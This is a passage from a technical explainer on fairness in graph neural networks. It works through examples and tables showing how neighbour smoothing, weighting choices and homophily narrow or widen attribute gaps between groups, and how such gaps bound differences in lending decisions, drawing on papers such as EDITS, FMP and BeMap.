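The smoothed gap also depends on which version of the graph is used. *PyGDebias* (Dong, Wang and colleagues), a software library that has two researchers in common with EDITS, lists Credit Defaulter with 200,526 edges, while the EDITS paper lists 1,436,858. The average card holder has about 13 neighbours in the first version and 96 in the second. If a person and all their neighbours are weighted equally, the person's own record makes up about 7% of the smoothed value in the first version and 1% in the second. The Recidivism graph has 403,977 edges in the library and 321,308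 in the EDITS paper. Two versions of a data set can have the same attribute gap but different smoothed gaps, so a report should state the number of edges.

### Gaps that come only from degrees

Symmetric weights can create a gap in an attribute that is the same for everyone. In a star graph, one person (the hub) has edges to four others (the leaves), who have no other edges. The hub has degree 4 and each leaf has degree 1, so every edge has weight $1/\sqrt{4 \times 1} = 0.5$. If everyone has the value 1, the hub's smoothed value is 4 × 0.5 = 2, and each leaf's is 0.5.

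| Weights | Hub | Each leaf |
|---|---|---|
| Row-normalised, with or without the node itself | 1 | 1 |
| Symmetric, without the node itself | 2 | 0.5 |
| Symmetric, with the node itself | 1.46 | 0.82 |
| EDITS, one hop with $\alpha = 0.5$ | 1.5 | 0.75 |

If a network consists of many such stars, with men as hubs and women as leaves, symmetric weights raise the gap in this constant attribute from 0 to 1.5, while row-normalised weights leave it at 0.

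Smoothing again with the EDITS weights does not remove the effect. The values stay at 1.5 and 0.75 after any number of hops, because the hub's value is now twice a leaf's, which is the ratio of the square roots of their degrees. In any connected network, repeated smoothing with these weights pulls every attribute towards values proportional to the square root of each node's degree.

A simple check is to add a column of ones to the data and smooth it with the other attributes. Any gap in that column then comes entirely from the edges. For the lender's clients, the gap is 0.07 with symmetric weights and no self-edges, which is small because women and men have similar degrees. An analyst can also compare the degrees directly. *Structural Bias Beyond Homophily* (2026) does this for several measures of a node's position, including degree, by normalising the difference between the group averages.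 It warns that groups with similar average degrees can still differ in how easily information reaches them.

With symmetric weights, the smoothed gap also depends on how the analyst normalises the attributes. Subtracting the same amount from everyone's income leaves the original gap unchanged but changes the smoothed gap, because symmetric smoothing turns that amount into a different number for each person. Using symmetric weights without self-edges, the lender's smoothed income gap is 21.6. If the analyst first subtracts the lowest income, 20, from everyone's, the gap becomes 23.0. Min-max normalisation includes this subtraction and dividing by the highest value does not, so the two methods can give different smoothed gaps even after converting back to euros.

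The choice of weights has a similar effect in this network. The table shows the lender's income gap, which is 30 before smoothing.

| Weights | Smoothed income gap |
|---|---|
| Row-normalised, without the node itself | 23.9 |
| Row-normalised, with the node itself | 26.7 |
| Symmetric, without the node itself | 21.6 |
| Symmetric, with the node itself | 25.9 |

Smoothing narrows the gap in all four results, but the size of the remaining gap differs by up to five thousand euros between them. Including the node itself leaves a larger gap in both cases, because each client's smoothed value then includes part of their own income.

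### Smoothing as a low-pass filter

Dong and colleagues use signal processing to explain how the attribute gap and the smoothed gap are related. A low-pass filter for sound keeps the slow vibrations and weakens the fast ones. On a network, a pattern is slow if neighbours have similar values and fast if values change from neighbour to neighbour.

Any column of values is a sum of such patterns. Each pattern has a frequency $\lambda$ between 0 and 2, which is an eigenvalue of the normalised Laplacian matrix. This matrix equals $I - A_{norm}$ when everyone has at least one edge. One round of smoothing with $P_{norm}$ multiplies each pattern by $1 - \alpha\lambda$.

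Two people with incomes of 20 and 40 are connected only to each other. Their incomes are the sum of a slow pattern, (30, 30), with $\lambda = 0$, and a fast pattern, (−10, 10), with $\lambda = 2$. Smoothing leaves the slow pattern unchanged. With $\alpha = 0.5$, it multiplies the fast pattern by 0, so both people end up with 30. With $\alpha = 1$, it multiplies the fast pattern by −1, so they swap incomes.

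Dong and colleagues prove that their propagation matrix is a low-pass filter when all the $\beta$ weights are positive and $\alpha = 1/\lambda_{max}$, where $\lambda_{max}$ is the network's highest frequency. The factor for hop $h$ at frequency $\lambda$ is then $(1 - \lambda/\lambda_{max})^h$, which falls steadily from 1 at the lowest frequency to 0 at the highest. They set $\alpha$ to 0.5 because $\lambda_{max}$ is at most 2.

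The ring examples fit this account. In the separate rings, neighbours always belong to the same group, so the difference between the group means is a pattern with $\lambda = 0$ and smoothing never changes it. In the alternating ring, the difference has $\lambda = 2$, so smoothing multiplies it by $1 - 2\alpha$. This factor is 0 when a node's own weight is 1/2, −1/3 when it is 1/3 and −1 when it is 0, which gives the differences of 0, −5 and −15 in the earlier table.

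Dong and colleagues conclude from this theorem that structural bias is equivalent to the attribute bias in the low-frequency patterns. This is a helpful way to think about the metric, but "equivalent" is too strong. The filter has no boundary between low and high frequencies. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a pattern with $\lambda = 0.5$ keeps 75% of its size after one hop and 56% after two, while one with $\lambda = 1.5$ keeps 25% and then 6%. The Wasserstein-1 distance also doesn't split into a part for each frequency, so it doesn't give each pattern's contribution to a gap.

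The propagation matrix is a graph filter, meaning a weighted sum of powers of a matrix that represents the edges. *Estimating Fair Graphs from Graph-Stationary Data* (Navarro, Buciulea and colleagues, 2025) describes such filters as the foundation of graph convolutional networks and as models of processes such as the spread of heat or opinions. The general form of a graph filter includes the unsmoothed values as a first term with its own weight. The sum in EDITS starts at the first hop, so the person's original value enters only through $1-\alpha$.

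### Correlations before and after smoothing

In *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Mitigating Sensitive Attribute Leakage*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) computed the Pearson correlation between each attribute and the sensitive attribute, then smoothed the data several times and computed it again.

For German Credit, they plotted the correlations of the first eight columns with gender, and those of the second and seventh changed markedly after smoothing. The seventh column was unrelated to gender before smoothing and highly correlated with it afterward. They call this sensitive attribute leakage. For Credit Defaulter, where the sensitive attribute is age, the correlations hardly changed.

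An analyst who ranked the columns of German Credit only before smoothing would therefore have missed one that matters afterward. The ranking affects the choice of columns to correct. Wang and colleagues used both rankings to choose which columns to hide from a model.

Smoothing can raise the correlation between an attribute and group without moving the groups apart, because it removes variation within the groups. In the separate rings, the correlation between income and group rises from 0.44 to 0.83, while the Wasserstein-1 distance stays at 15.

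The same effect can amplify a difference due to chance, as in the earlier example of friends in circles of five. The average client in German Credit has 44 neighbours. If each client averaged 45 independent values from their own gender and the difference in means stayed the same, a correlation of 0.03, which is typical of chance in 1,000 records, would become about 0.20. The real effect would be smaller because only some edges connect clients of the same gender.

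Shuffling an attribute across all nodes and smoothing it again, as in the earlier test, would show whether a change like the one in the seventh column goes beyond this.

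## Why smoothing narrows or widens the gap

When people have neighbours from the other group, smoothing pulls the two group averages together, which narrows the gap. Smoothing also evens out differences between individuals, so each group's values lie closer to the group's average and the groups become easier to tell apart. Which effect is larger depends mainly on how many neighbours people have and how many of those belong to their own group.

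### Two equal groups with normal attributes

Suppose two groups of equal size have normally distributed values with means $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ and the same standard deviation $\sigma$. Each person has $k$ neighbours, a share $h$ of whom belong to the person's own group. The neighbours from each group are drawn at random. Smoothing replaces each person's value with the plain average of the neighbours' values.

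A member of group A then averages $hk$ values from A and $(1-h)k$ values from B, and a member of B does the reverse. The smoothed means are

$$\mu_A' = h\mu_A + (1-h)\mu_B, \qquad \mu_B' = h\mu_B + (1-h)\mu_A$$

Subtracting one from the other gives

$$\mu_B' - \mu_A' = (2h-1)(\mu_B - \mu_A)$$

The average of $k$ independent values has a variance of $\sigma^2/k$, so the spread within each group falls from $\sigma$ to $\sigma/\sqrt{k}$. If $d$ is the standardised gap before smoothing, the standardised gap afterwards is

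$$d' = (2h-1)\sqrt{k}\;d$$

It grows when $k(2h-1)^2$ is greater than 1.

The standardised gap $d$ also determines how accurately a person's group can be guessed from the value. The best rule puts the cut-off halfway between the two means and is right with probability $\Phi(d/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) use this formula to study repeated smoothing in *A Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Oversmoothing in Graph Neural Networks*.

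The table applies these formulas to groups whose means are 0.5 apart, with a spread of 1 and 20 neighbours per person.

| | Before smoothing | 90% of neighbours from own group | 60% of neighbours from own group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Spread within groups | 1 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Standardised gap | 0.5 | 1.79 | 0.45 |
| Accuracy of guessing the group | 60% | 81% | 59% |

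In the third column, $k(2h-1)^2$ is 12.8, and the means move closer together while the groups become much easier to tell apart. In the last column, $k(2h-1)^2$ is 0.8, and both the difference in means and the accuracy fall.

The more neighbours people have, the less homophily it takes to widen the standardised gap:

| Neighbours per person | Own-group share above which the standardised gap grows |
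|---|---|
| 4 | 75% |
| 9 | 67% |
| 20 | 61% |
| 100 | 55% |

The condition squares $2h-1$, so the same happens when most neighbours come from the other group. If only 10% of a person's 20 neighbours belong to their own group, the group that had the higher mean before smoothing has the lower mean afterwards. The difference in means is −0.4, and the accuracy is again 81%.

A person's neighbours are seldom a random sample, because friends tend to resemble each other. If the neighbours' values have a correlation of $r$ beyond what their groups explain, the variance of their average is $\sigma^2(1+(k-1)r)/k$. With $r = 0.1$, the spread in the third column would be 0.38 instead of 0.22, and the accuracy would be 70%. The simple formula therefore tends to overstate how much smoothing separates the groups.

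### Why the raw gap and the standardised gap disagree

The two groups' distributions have the same shape and spread, so the Wasserstein-1 distance equals the difference in means. When 90% of neighbours are from the same group, smoothing lowers this distance from 0.5 to 0.4 but raises the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic from 0.20 to 0.63. The raw gap measures how far apart the groups are in original units, while the standardised gap and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic measure how little they overlap.

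The raw gap is the better measure for a scoring rule with fixed weights. If a lender gives two points for each unit of the attribute, the groups' average scores differ by 1.0 before smoothing and 0.8 after.

If a model has not been trained yet, its weights can still change. Multiplying the smoothed values by 4.5, for example, would bring the spread back to 1 and make the difference in means 1.8. The standardised gap is the better guide for such a model, because changing the weight on an attribute does not affect it.

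Under the assumptions above, smoothing cannot widen the raw gap, because $2h-1$ lies between −1 and 1. If the raw gap grows after smoothing, that is a sign that one of the assumptions is wrong. Usually it means that people's edges depend on their values as well as on their group.

### The weight on a person's own value

If a person's own value has weight $w$ in the average and the neighbours share the rest equally, the standardised gap becomes

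$$d' = \frac{w + (1-w)(2h-1)}{\sqrt{w^2 + (1-w)^2/k}}\;d$$

The table gives the standardised gap and the accuracy for the same example, where they start at 0.5 and 60%.

| Weight on own value | 90% from own group | 60% from own group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.79 (81%) | 0.45 (59%) |
| 1/21, the same as each neighbour | 1.85 (82%) | 0.55 (61%) |
| 1/2 | 0.88 (67%) | 0.59 (62%) |

When 60% of each person's neighbours are from that person's own group, smoothing makes the groups slightly harder to tell apart if it leaves out the person's own value, and slightly easier if it includes it. Giving the person's own value more weight preserves more of the difference in means but removes less of the spread.

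*FairSIN* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that smoothing helps a predictor identify people's groups whenever people are more likely to connect within their own group. The predictor gives each person a score for each of the two groups, and smoothing increases the average lead of the correct group's score over the other.

One version of smoothing adds the average of the neighbours' values to a person's own value. Let $h$ be the share of a person's neighbours who belong to the same group as that person. The gap between the two groups' means is $2h-1$ times as large in the neighbours' average as in the original values, so the gap in the sum is $2h$ times the original. The gap widens when $h$ is above one half. For example, with $h = 0.9$, a gap of 0.5 would grow to 0.9.

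The increase comes from adding the two values instead of averaging them. Averaging would give a difference of 0.45, which is less than the original 0.5. Halving every value does not change how well anyone can guess the group, so the difference alone is a poor measure of leakage.

That conclusion still holds for the standardised gap in most cases. Adding the neighbours' average to a person's own value is equivalent to giving each a weight of one half. With 20 neighbours, the standardised gap then grows when more than about 51% of them belong to the person's own group.

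### A condition for groups of unequal size

Jiang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *FMP*, extend the analysis to random graphs with groups of any size. Their model has four settings: the number of people $n$, the probability $\rho$ that two people share an edge, the sensitive homophily $h$, and the share $c$ of people who belong to one of the groups. Edges form independently, with probability $p$ between two members of the same group and $q$ between members of different groups:

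$$p = \frac{\rho h}{c^2+(1-c)^2}, \qquad q = \frac{\rho(1-h)}{2c(1-c)}$$

The attributes are normally distributed, with a different mean in each group but the same covariance.

Their measure of bias is based on mutual information, which is how much a person's attributes reduce the uncertainty about their group. It is zero when the two are unrelated and, for two equal groups, at most 0.69. They cannot calculate it exactly, so they use an upper bound:

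$$I \le -(1-c)\ln\!\left[(1-c)+c\,e^{-D_1}\right] - c\ln\!\left[c+(1-c)\,e^{-D_2}\right]$$

$D_1$ and $D_2$ are the Kullback-Leibler divergences between the groups' distributions, which measure how much one distribution differs from another. For a single attribute with the same spread in both groups, each equals $d^2/2$, where $d$ is the standardised gap. With groups of equal size and a gap of 0.5, the bound is 0.06, about twice the exact value. After smoothing over the person's own value and those of 20 neighbours, 90% of them from the same group, the bound is 0.53.

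Their main theorem states when smoothing raises this bound. It needs three quantities:

- $a$ is the share of the average that comes from group A for a member of A;
- $b$ is the share of the average that comes from group A for a member of B;
- $m$ is the number of values that a person averages, including their own, in whichever group has fewer.

Smoothing multiplies the difference in means by $a-b$ and divides the variance by about $m$. The bound rises if

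$$(a-b)^2\,m > 1$$

For equal groups, this is almost the same as $k(2h-1)^2 > 1$. The theorem's formulas contain misprints in the main text, so the versions to use are those in the proof in Appendix C.

The next table applies the condition to 1,000 people with 20 neighbours on average and a homophily of 0.9.

| | 500 and 500 people | 900 and 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| Share from A for a member of A ($a$) | 0.90 | 0.95 |
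| Share from A for a member of B ($b$) | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| Remaining share of the difference in means ($a-b$) | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| Values averaged ($m$) | 21 | 13 |
| $(a-b)^2 m$ | 13.7 | 0.5 |

In the second network, members of the minority group B have about ten neighbours from the majority and two from their own group, so smoothing removes most of the difference in means. A homophily of 0.9 is high for groups of equal size but close to the 0.82 expected by chance for a 90/10 split.

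The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a value below 1 does not prove that the groups become harder to tell apart. In the second network, smoothing also leaves the minority with more spread than the majority, and a model could use that difference to guess a node's group.

The published counts for four of the data sets give rough predictions.

| Data set | Neighbours per person | Remaining share of the difference in means | $(a-b)^2 m$ |
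|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | 18 | 0.88 | 10 |
| German Credit | 44 | 0.46 | 7 |
| Credit Defaulter | 96 | 0.31 | 3 |
| Recidivism | 34 | 0.07 | 0.2 |

The model predicts that smoothing makes the groups easier to tell apart in the first three datasets and makes racial groups almost indistinguishable in Recidivism. The Pokec-z row assumes that the 1,235,916 edges listed by Jiang and colleagues include every friendship in both directions. The predictions for the other three datasets are less reliable because their edges join people with similar records, while the theorem assumes that edges depend only on group.

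Jiang and colleagues tested the theory on synthetic networks of about 10,000 people with around ten neighbours each. Smoothing increased the difference between groups more when homophily was higher, when the network was denser or larger, and when the groups were closer to equal in size. The number of people and the density affect the condition for widening the gap almost entirely through their product, the average number of neighbours. A social network that doubles in size while its users keep the same number of friends would therefore not become more biased by this measure, although Jiang and colleagues conclude that larger graphs amplify bias.

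The proof also leaves out chance variation in how many neighbours come from each group, which adds to the spread. For equal groups, including it changes the condition to about

$$k(2h-1)^2 > 1 + h(1-h)d^2$$

Random variation in how many neighbours come from each group hardly matters when the gap is small. But if the groups start three standard deviations apart and 70% of neighbours are from the same group on average, smoothing needs more than 18 neighbours to widen the standardised gap, compared with more than 6 if this variation is ignored.

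### Tighter groups with moving averages

In their paper on *BeMap*, a method that balances each person's neighbours between groups, Lin, Kang and colleagues (2023) explain the effect of smoothing entirely through the spread within groups. They split each person's embedding into a fair part and a remainder that causes unequal predictions. They define bias as 1 divided by the average squared distance between a person's remainder and their group's average remainder, so bias rises as the spread within groups shrinks.

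Their theorem states that smoothing with row-normalised weights multiplies the average squared distance by the average of $1/d_i$, where $d_i$ is a person's degree. If everyone has 20 neighbours, this factor is 1/20, which matches the fall in variance derived above. Uneven degrees make the reduction smaller. If half the people have 2 neighbours and half have 38, the average degree is still 20, but the average of $1/d_i$ is 0.26. The inequality at the end of the theorem is reversed, since a shorter distance means more bias under their definition.

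Tighter groups are easier to tell apart only if their averages stay apart. Lin and colleagues claim that the averages do stay apart, because row-normalised weights add up to one. The proof in their Appendix C shows only that the average over all people stays the same. It also assumes a random graph in which every pair of people is equally likely to share an edge.

When members of both groups have the same mix of neighbours, smoothing moves the two group averages to the same point. With equal groups, 20 neighbours per node and means of 0 and 0.5, both smoothed means would be about 0.25. Bias by this measure would rise roughly 20-fold, while the accuracy of guessing a node's group from the attribute would fall from 60% to 50%.

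The alternating ring in the previous section is another counterexample, because its row-normalised weights reversed the order of the group means. The claim is a reasonable approximation for a network like Pokec-z, where 95% of friendships are within a region, but not for networks in general.

Lin and colleagues also tested on Pokec-z whether smoothing reveals group membership in practice. They trained two models with two layers each to predict users' working field without using their region. One was a graph convolutional network, and the other was identical except that it did no smoothing. They then froze the first layer of each model and trained a logistic regression to predict users' regions from its output.

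Without smoothing, the logistic regression assigned every user to the larger region. With smoothing, it was much more accurate for users whose neighbours mostly came from the smaller region.

Smoothing can turn many weak clues to a node's group into a strong one. Suppose ten independent attributes each have a standardised gap of 0.1. Their combined gap is $0.1 \times \sqrt{10} \approx 0.32$, enough to guess a node's group correctly 56% of the time when the groups are equal in size. After averaging over 18 neighbours, 95% of them from the same group, the combined gap is 1.21 and the accuracy is 73%.

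The unsmoothed output may have contained information about region despite the test result. About 64% of the users are in the larger region, so a classifier trained to maximize overall accuracy will predict that region for everyone when the output is only weakly related to region. Balanced accuracy would have been a fairer comparison.

### Repeated smoothing

Wu and colleagues study repeated smoothing. They call the shrinking difference between class means the mixing effect and the shrinking spread within each class the denoising effect. They regard denoising as desirable because the model is supposed to tell their classes apart. The same mathematics applies to demographic groups, where denoising reveals people's group.

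They use a random graph with two equal classes, edge probabilities $p$ within a class and $q$ between classes, and row-normalised weights. After $n$ hops, the difference in means is approximately

$$\left(\frac{p-q}{p+q}\right)^n(\mu_B-\mu_A)$$

The fraction in brackets equals $2h-1$, so every hop shrinks the difference by the same factor.

The spread, by contrast, falls quickly at first, because each hop brings in people whose values were not yet part of the average. The fall slows once the average includes almost everyone. Wu and colleagues prove that the spread can never fall below $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of people in the network.

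The table shows approximate results for 1,000 people in two equal groups. Everyone has 20 neighbours, 18 of them from their own group.

| Hops | Difference in means | Spread | Standardised gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 1.8 | 81% |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 4.1 | 98% |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 6.0 | over 99% |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 4.9 | 99% |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 1.7 | 80% |
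| 20 | 0.006 | 0.03 | 0.2 | 54% |

Accuracy peaks at three hops, when each node's average includes most of the network. After that, the difference in means falls by a fifth at every hop while the spread hardly changes. After about 16 hops, the groups are harder to tell apart than before smoothing. If only 12 of the 20 neighbours came from the same group, the standardised gap would shrink immediately, from 0.5 to 0.45 after one hop and 0.26 after two.

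Wu and colleagues show that the peak comes early even in large networks, because a few hops are enough to reach almost everyone. For a million people, their formula gives fewer than ten hops. Many widely used graph neural networks have four layers or fewer, so in a network with strong homophily they tend to operate in the range where smoothing makes groups easier to tell apart.

An analyst may not see this fall, because the spread in the table includes chance variation that affects everyone equally. After ten hops, everyone's value is close to the average of the whole network, which differs by chance from the midpoint between the two population means. A cut-off fixed at this midpoint in advance then misclassifies many people.

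Measuring the gap within one network compares people with each other, so a shift that affects everyone equally does not change the result. In the network above, the measured standardised gap would be about 10 after three hops and keep rising. In real networks, where the share of own-group neighbours varies from person to person, it would level off. A measured standardised gap that does not fall after many hops is therefore compatible with the theory.

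Some of the drop in accuracy in deep models also comes from training difficulty rather than the data. Wu and colleagues compared models that only smooth and then classify with models that also learn weights at every layer. Both can represent the same rules on their synthetic networks, but the models with extra weights lost accuracy after fewer layers because they were harder to train.

Some models mix each person's original value back in at every hop, which keeps the difference in means from vanishing. If the original value gets a weight of 10% and 90% of neighbours come from the same group, 36% of the difference remains even after infinitely many hops. The spread also falls less, because each person averages less over others. Wu and colleagues found that such models perform better with many layers but can have a lower peak accuracy in large networks or those with strong communities.

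### Slow patterns that follow the groups

The low-pass filter described earlier can shrink the group difference more slowly than other patterns, so that after a few hops most of the remaining variation is between the groups. In a network with two equal groups, where everyone has the same share $h$ of neighbours from their own group, the difference between the group means is a pattern with frequency $\lambda = 2(1-h)$. With $h = 0.9$, the frequency is 0.2, and each round of averaging over neighbours keeps 80% of the pattern. In a random network with 20 neighbours per person, each round keeps at most about 44% of almost all the other patterns, apart from the overall average, which does not change.

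Pérez-Peralta and colleagues build their theory on this idea. They treat smoothing as a continuous process, like heat spreading through the network, in which a pattern with frequency $\lambda$ fades as $e^{-\lambda t}$ over time $t$. Low-frequency patterns last longest, so one that follows the groups makes the gap persist.

This suggests a check that needs no model, in which the analyst computes the network's slowest patterns and correlates each with group membership. For German Credit, Pérez-Peralta and colleagues plot these correlations and divide each one by the pattern's frequency, so a slow pattern counts for more than a fast one with the same correlation. The check uses only the edges and the group labels, so it can show which differences would last but not whether the recorded attributes contain them.

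Their definition of fairness requires the raw gap, meaning the difference between the groups' average values, to approach zero as smoothing continues. This condition makes sense if the final layer has fixed weights, because the raw gap then limits how far the groups' average predictions can differ. It is a poor guide to what a model could learn from the smoothed values, because the raw gap can shrink at every hop while the groups become easier to separate.

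### When edges depend on the values themselves

The two synthetic networks of Dong and colleagues, described earlier, show the difference between edges that ignore people's values and edges that follow them.

When men and women have different attribute means but edges form at random, the neighbours' average has the same expected value in both groups, so the remaining difference in means comes only from each person's own value. If everyone has exactly two neighbours and the convolution weights a person's own value and the two neighbours' values equally, the difference in means falls from 3 to 1. The spread hardly changes, because two neighbours are too few to average out much of the variation.

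In the second, the groups start with the same distribution, but the men with the highest values and the women with the lowest each form a separate community, and everyone else forms a third. The chance of an edge is 5% within each of the first two communities, 1% within the third, and 0.02% between the third and either of the others.

A simpler version with one attribute shows how large the resulting gap can be. Suppose the half of the men with the highest values are connected only to each other, and the half of the women with the lowest values are likewise connected only to each other. The remaining men and women form a mixed community. If everyone has many neighbours, smoothing gives each person roughly the average of their community.

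| Community | Average before smoothing | Smoothed value |
|---|---|---|
| Top half of men | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Bottom half of women | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Bottom half of men | −0.8 | 0 |
| Top half of women | 0.8 | 0 |

Before smoothing, the men and the women both average 0. Afterwards, the men average 0.4 and the women −0.4, a gap of 0.8 standard deviations. The accuracy of guessing a person's group from this value rises from 50% to 75%, because the smoothed value identifies the group of everyone outside the mixed community.

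The derivation at the start of this section assumes that neighbours are selected at random within each group, which rules out such a gap. Sensitive homophily would not reveal the problem either, since it counts edges within groups but does not account for which members have them.

Smoothing can also create a difference in means when no edge joins the two groups. Suppose one man earns 80 thousand euros and has edges to three men who earn 20 thousand each. Four women earn 35 thousand each and have edges only to each other. Both groups average 35 thousand. If each person's own income has the same weight as each neighbour's, the high earner's smoothed income is 35 thousand and the other three men's is 50 thousand. The men now average 46.25 thousand and the women still average 35 thousand. The high earner's income counts for more after smoothing because it enters the averages of three people who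 have no other neighbours.

Shuffling incomes within each group and smoothing again, as described earlier, separates this effect from ordinary mixing. For the lender's six clients, the smoothed gap was 2.5 thousand euros higher than the average gap after shuffling, because the only edge between a woman and a man joins the highest-earning woman and the lowest-earning man, whose incomes differ by just 10 thousand.

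## From a gap in the data to a gap in decisions

A small gap between two groups' records limits how much their average scores can differ, but not how much their approval rates can differ.

### What a small distance guarantees

Suppose a lender's model gives each person a score, and the score changes by at most $L$ when the record changes by one unit. The groups' average scores then differ by at most $L$ times the joint Wasserstein-1 distance between their records:

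$$|\bar f_A - \bar f_B| \le L \cdot W_1(A,B)$$

When the analyst pairs records from the two groups as closely as possible, the scores in each pair differ by at most $L$ times the distance between the two records. Averaging over the pairs gives the limit.

In both eight-person income examples, the distance between the groups is 15 thousand euros. If the score changes by at most 0.01 per thousand euros, the groups' average scores differ by at most 0.15. A score of 0.01 per thousand euros of income reaches this limit in the first example but gives no difference in the second, where the average incomes are equal. A different score reaches the limit in the second example. It is 0.01 for every thousand euros between a person's income and 40 or 60 thousand, whichever is nearer. Everyone in group A then scores 0, and the people in group B score 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, an average of 0.15.

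For any two groups, some scores reach the limit or come arbitrarily close to it. Dong and colleagues use this fact to estimate the distance while correcting a data set. They train a small neural network to maximize the difference between the groups' average outputs, and they cap its weights so that the output cannot change too quickly. The result is the distance multiplied by an unknown constant, so it can guide a correction but has no units.

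The limit requires the joint distance, not the gaps in single attributes. In the home and car example, the gap in each attribute is zero, but if a lender gives one point to clients who own exactly one of the two, everyone in group B gets a point and nobody in group A does.

For a graph neural network with one layer, the limit applies to the smoothed records, because each score depends only on the person's own smoothed record. With two layers, a score also depends on the first layer's outputs for the neighbours, so a small gap between the groups' smoothed records guarantees less. A strict limit would have to be based on the distance between the groups' whole neighbourhoods.

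### Why a cut-off breaks the guarantee

Suppose everyone in group A scores 0.49, everyone in group B scores 0.51, and the lender approves anyone who scores 0.5 or more. The distance between the groups' scores is 0.02, but the lender approves all of B and none of A, so the statistical parity difference is 1.

Only cut-offs between 0.49 and 0.51 have this effect. The difference in approval rates, averaged over all cut-offs from 0 to 1, is 0.02, the same as the distance. But a lender uses only one cut-off, and training tends to place it where it separates good from bad risks.

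The problem is smaller when scores are spread out. If no interval of scores of width $w$ contains more than a share $Cw$ of one group, then for any cut-off

$$\Delta_{SP} \le \sqrt{2\,C\,W_1}$$

where $W_1$ is the distance between the groups' scores. The reason is that the spread-out group's cumulative curve cannot climb faster than $C$. If the two curves are $\delta$ apart at the cut-off, they need a width of at least $\delta/C$ to meet again, so the area between them is at least that of a triangle, $\delta^2/(2C)$. With one group's scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, $C$ is 1, and a distance of 0.02 allows a difference in approval rates of up to 20 points.

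Some researchers therefore measure a model's bias before the cut-off. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On Structural Explanation of Bias in Graph Neural Networks*, compare the groups' predicted probabilities with the Wasserstein distance, because turning probabilities into labels can lose information about bias. This measure is steadier, but in the example it would be only 0.02 for a model that rejects an entire group.

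### The limit that holds for any decision rule

Total variation does limit the difference in approval rates:

$$\Delta_{SP} \le TV(A,B)$$

A decision rule approves some records and rejects the rest. Total variation is the largest difference between the two groups' shares in any set of records, so the gap in approval rates can't exceed it under any rule. In the example with scores of 0.49 and 0.51, total variation is 1, which is correct because a cutoff of 0.50 would approve everyone in one group and no one in the other. The equal opportunity difference has the same limit, but with total variation calculated only among people whose true label is positive.

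The best possible balanced accuracy for guessing a person's group from their attributes is (1 + TV) / 2. If it is 60%, no rule using the same attributes can produce a difference of more than 20 points between the groups' decision rates. The calculation also works in reverse, because a decision can serve as a guess of the person's group. Dong and colleagues report a statistical parity difference of 43.1 points for a graph convolutional network on German Credit. Clients' gender can therefore be guessed from its decisions alone with a balanced accuracy of about 72%, although the average attribute gap is only 0.0063.

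In data with many attributes, total variation is often close to 1, so this limit rules out almost nothing. Also, a classifier that does no better than chance at telling the groups apart does not guarantee that total variation is small, because it may have missed part of the difference.

### How learned weights magnify a small gap

The value of $L$ depends on training. Suppose a lender's model turns an attribute $x$ into a probability with the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-w(x-0.5)})$, whose steepest slope is $w/4$. The table shows the result when $x$ is 0.49 for everyone in group A and 0.51 for everyone in group B.

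| Weight $w$ | $L$ | Probability in A | Probability in B | Difference | $L \cdot W_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.490 | 0.510 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 25 | 0.269 | 0.731 | 0.46 | 0.5 |
| 500 | 125 | 0.007 | 0.993 | 0.99 | 2.5 |

Training raises the weight if doing so predicts the labels better. If people in B repay more often, even this narrow attribute helps predict repayment, so a large weight improves the predictions. Many training procedures penalise large weights, which slows the weight's growth but does not prevent it. In a network with several layers, the factors can multiply, so three layers that each stretch differences fivefold can together stretch them 125-fold.

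Scaling has no lasting effect for the same reason. In the earlier example, one mistyped income cut the min-max gap from 0.25 to 0.025. A model can give everyone the same scores as before by using a weight about ten times as large.

The overlap between the groups limits how differently a model can treat them. In the previous section's example, where 90% of neighbours come from a person's own group, smoothing narrowed the raw gap. But with a cut-off halfway between the groups, it would raise the statistical parity difference from 20 to 63 percentage points.

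### The link across six data sets

Dong and colleagues report the attribute gap in six data sets and the decisions that three graph neural networks make on them. The networks are a graph convolutional network (GCN), GraphSAGE and GIN. GraphSAGE and GIN combine the neighbours' values differently from the GCN.

| Data set | Average attribute gap (× 0.001) | GCN parity difference (points) | GraphSAGE | GIN |
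|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | 0.43 | 5.7 ± 1.2 | 7.1 | 5.2 |
| UCSD34 | 0.53 | 1.3 ± 0.4 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Pokec-n | 0.54 | 3.4 ± 0.4 | 3.9 | 5.9 |
| Recidivism | 0.95 | 7.9 ± 0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| Credit Defaulter | 2.46 | 12.9 ± 0.1 | 17.0 | 12.2 |
| German Credit | 6.33 | 43.1 ± 2.5 | 26.8 | 18.6 |

The rank correlation between the attribute gap and the GCN's parity difference across the six data sets is 0.83, where 1 would mean that both put the data sets in the same order. Of the 720 possible orders, 21 match the gap's order at least this well, so a random order would do so about 3% of the time.

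The agreement comes from the three data sets with the largest gaps. The other three are out of order, and Pokec-z has the smallest gap but more than four times the parity difference of UCSD34. Their gaps differ by only about 0.0001, too little to rank them.

The size of the parity difference is harder to predict than the order. For each 0.001 of attribute gap, the GCN has a parity difference of 2.4 points on UCSD34 and 13.3 on Pokec-z.

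The choice of measure also matters. The next table gives the rank correlations for the average gap, the total gap (the average times the number of attributes) and the structural bias metric.

| Data measure | GCN | GraphSAGE | GIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average attribute gap | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Total attribute gap | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Structural bias | 0.94 | 0.77 | 1.00 |

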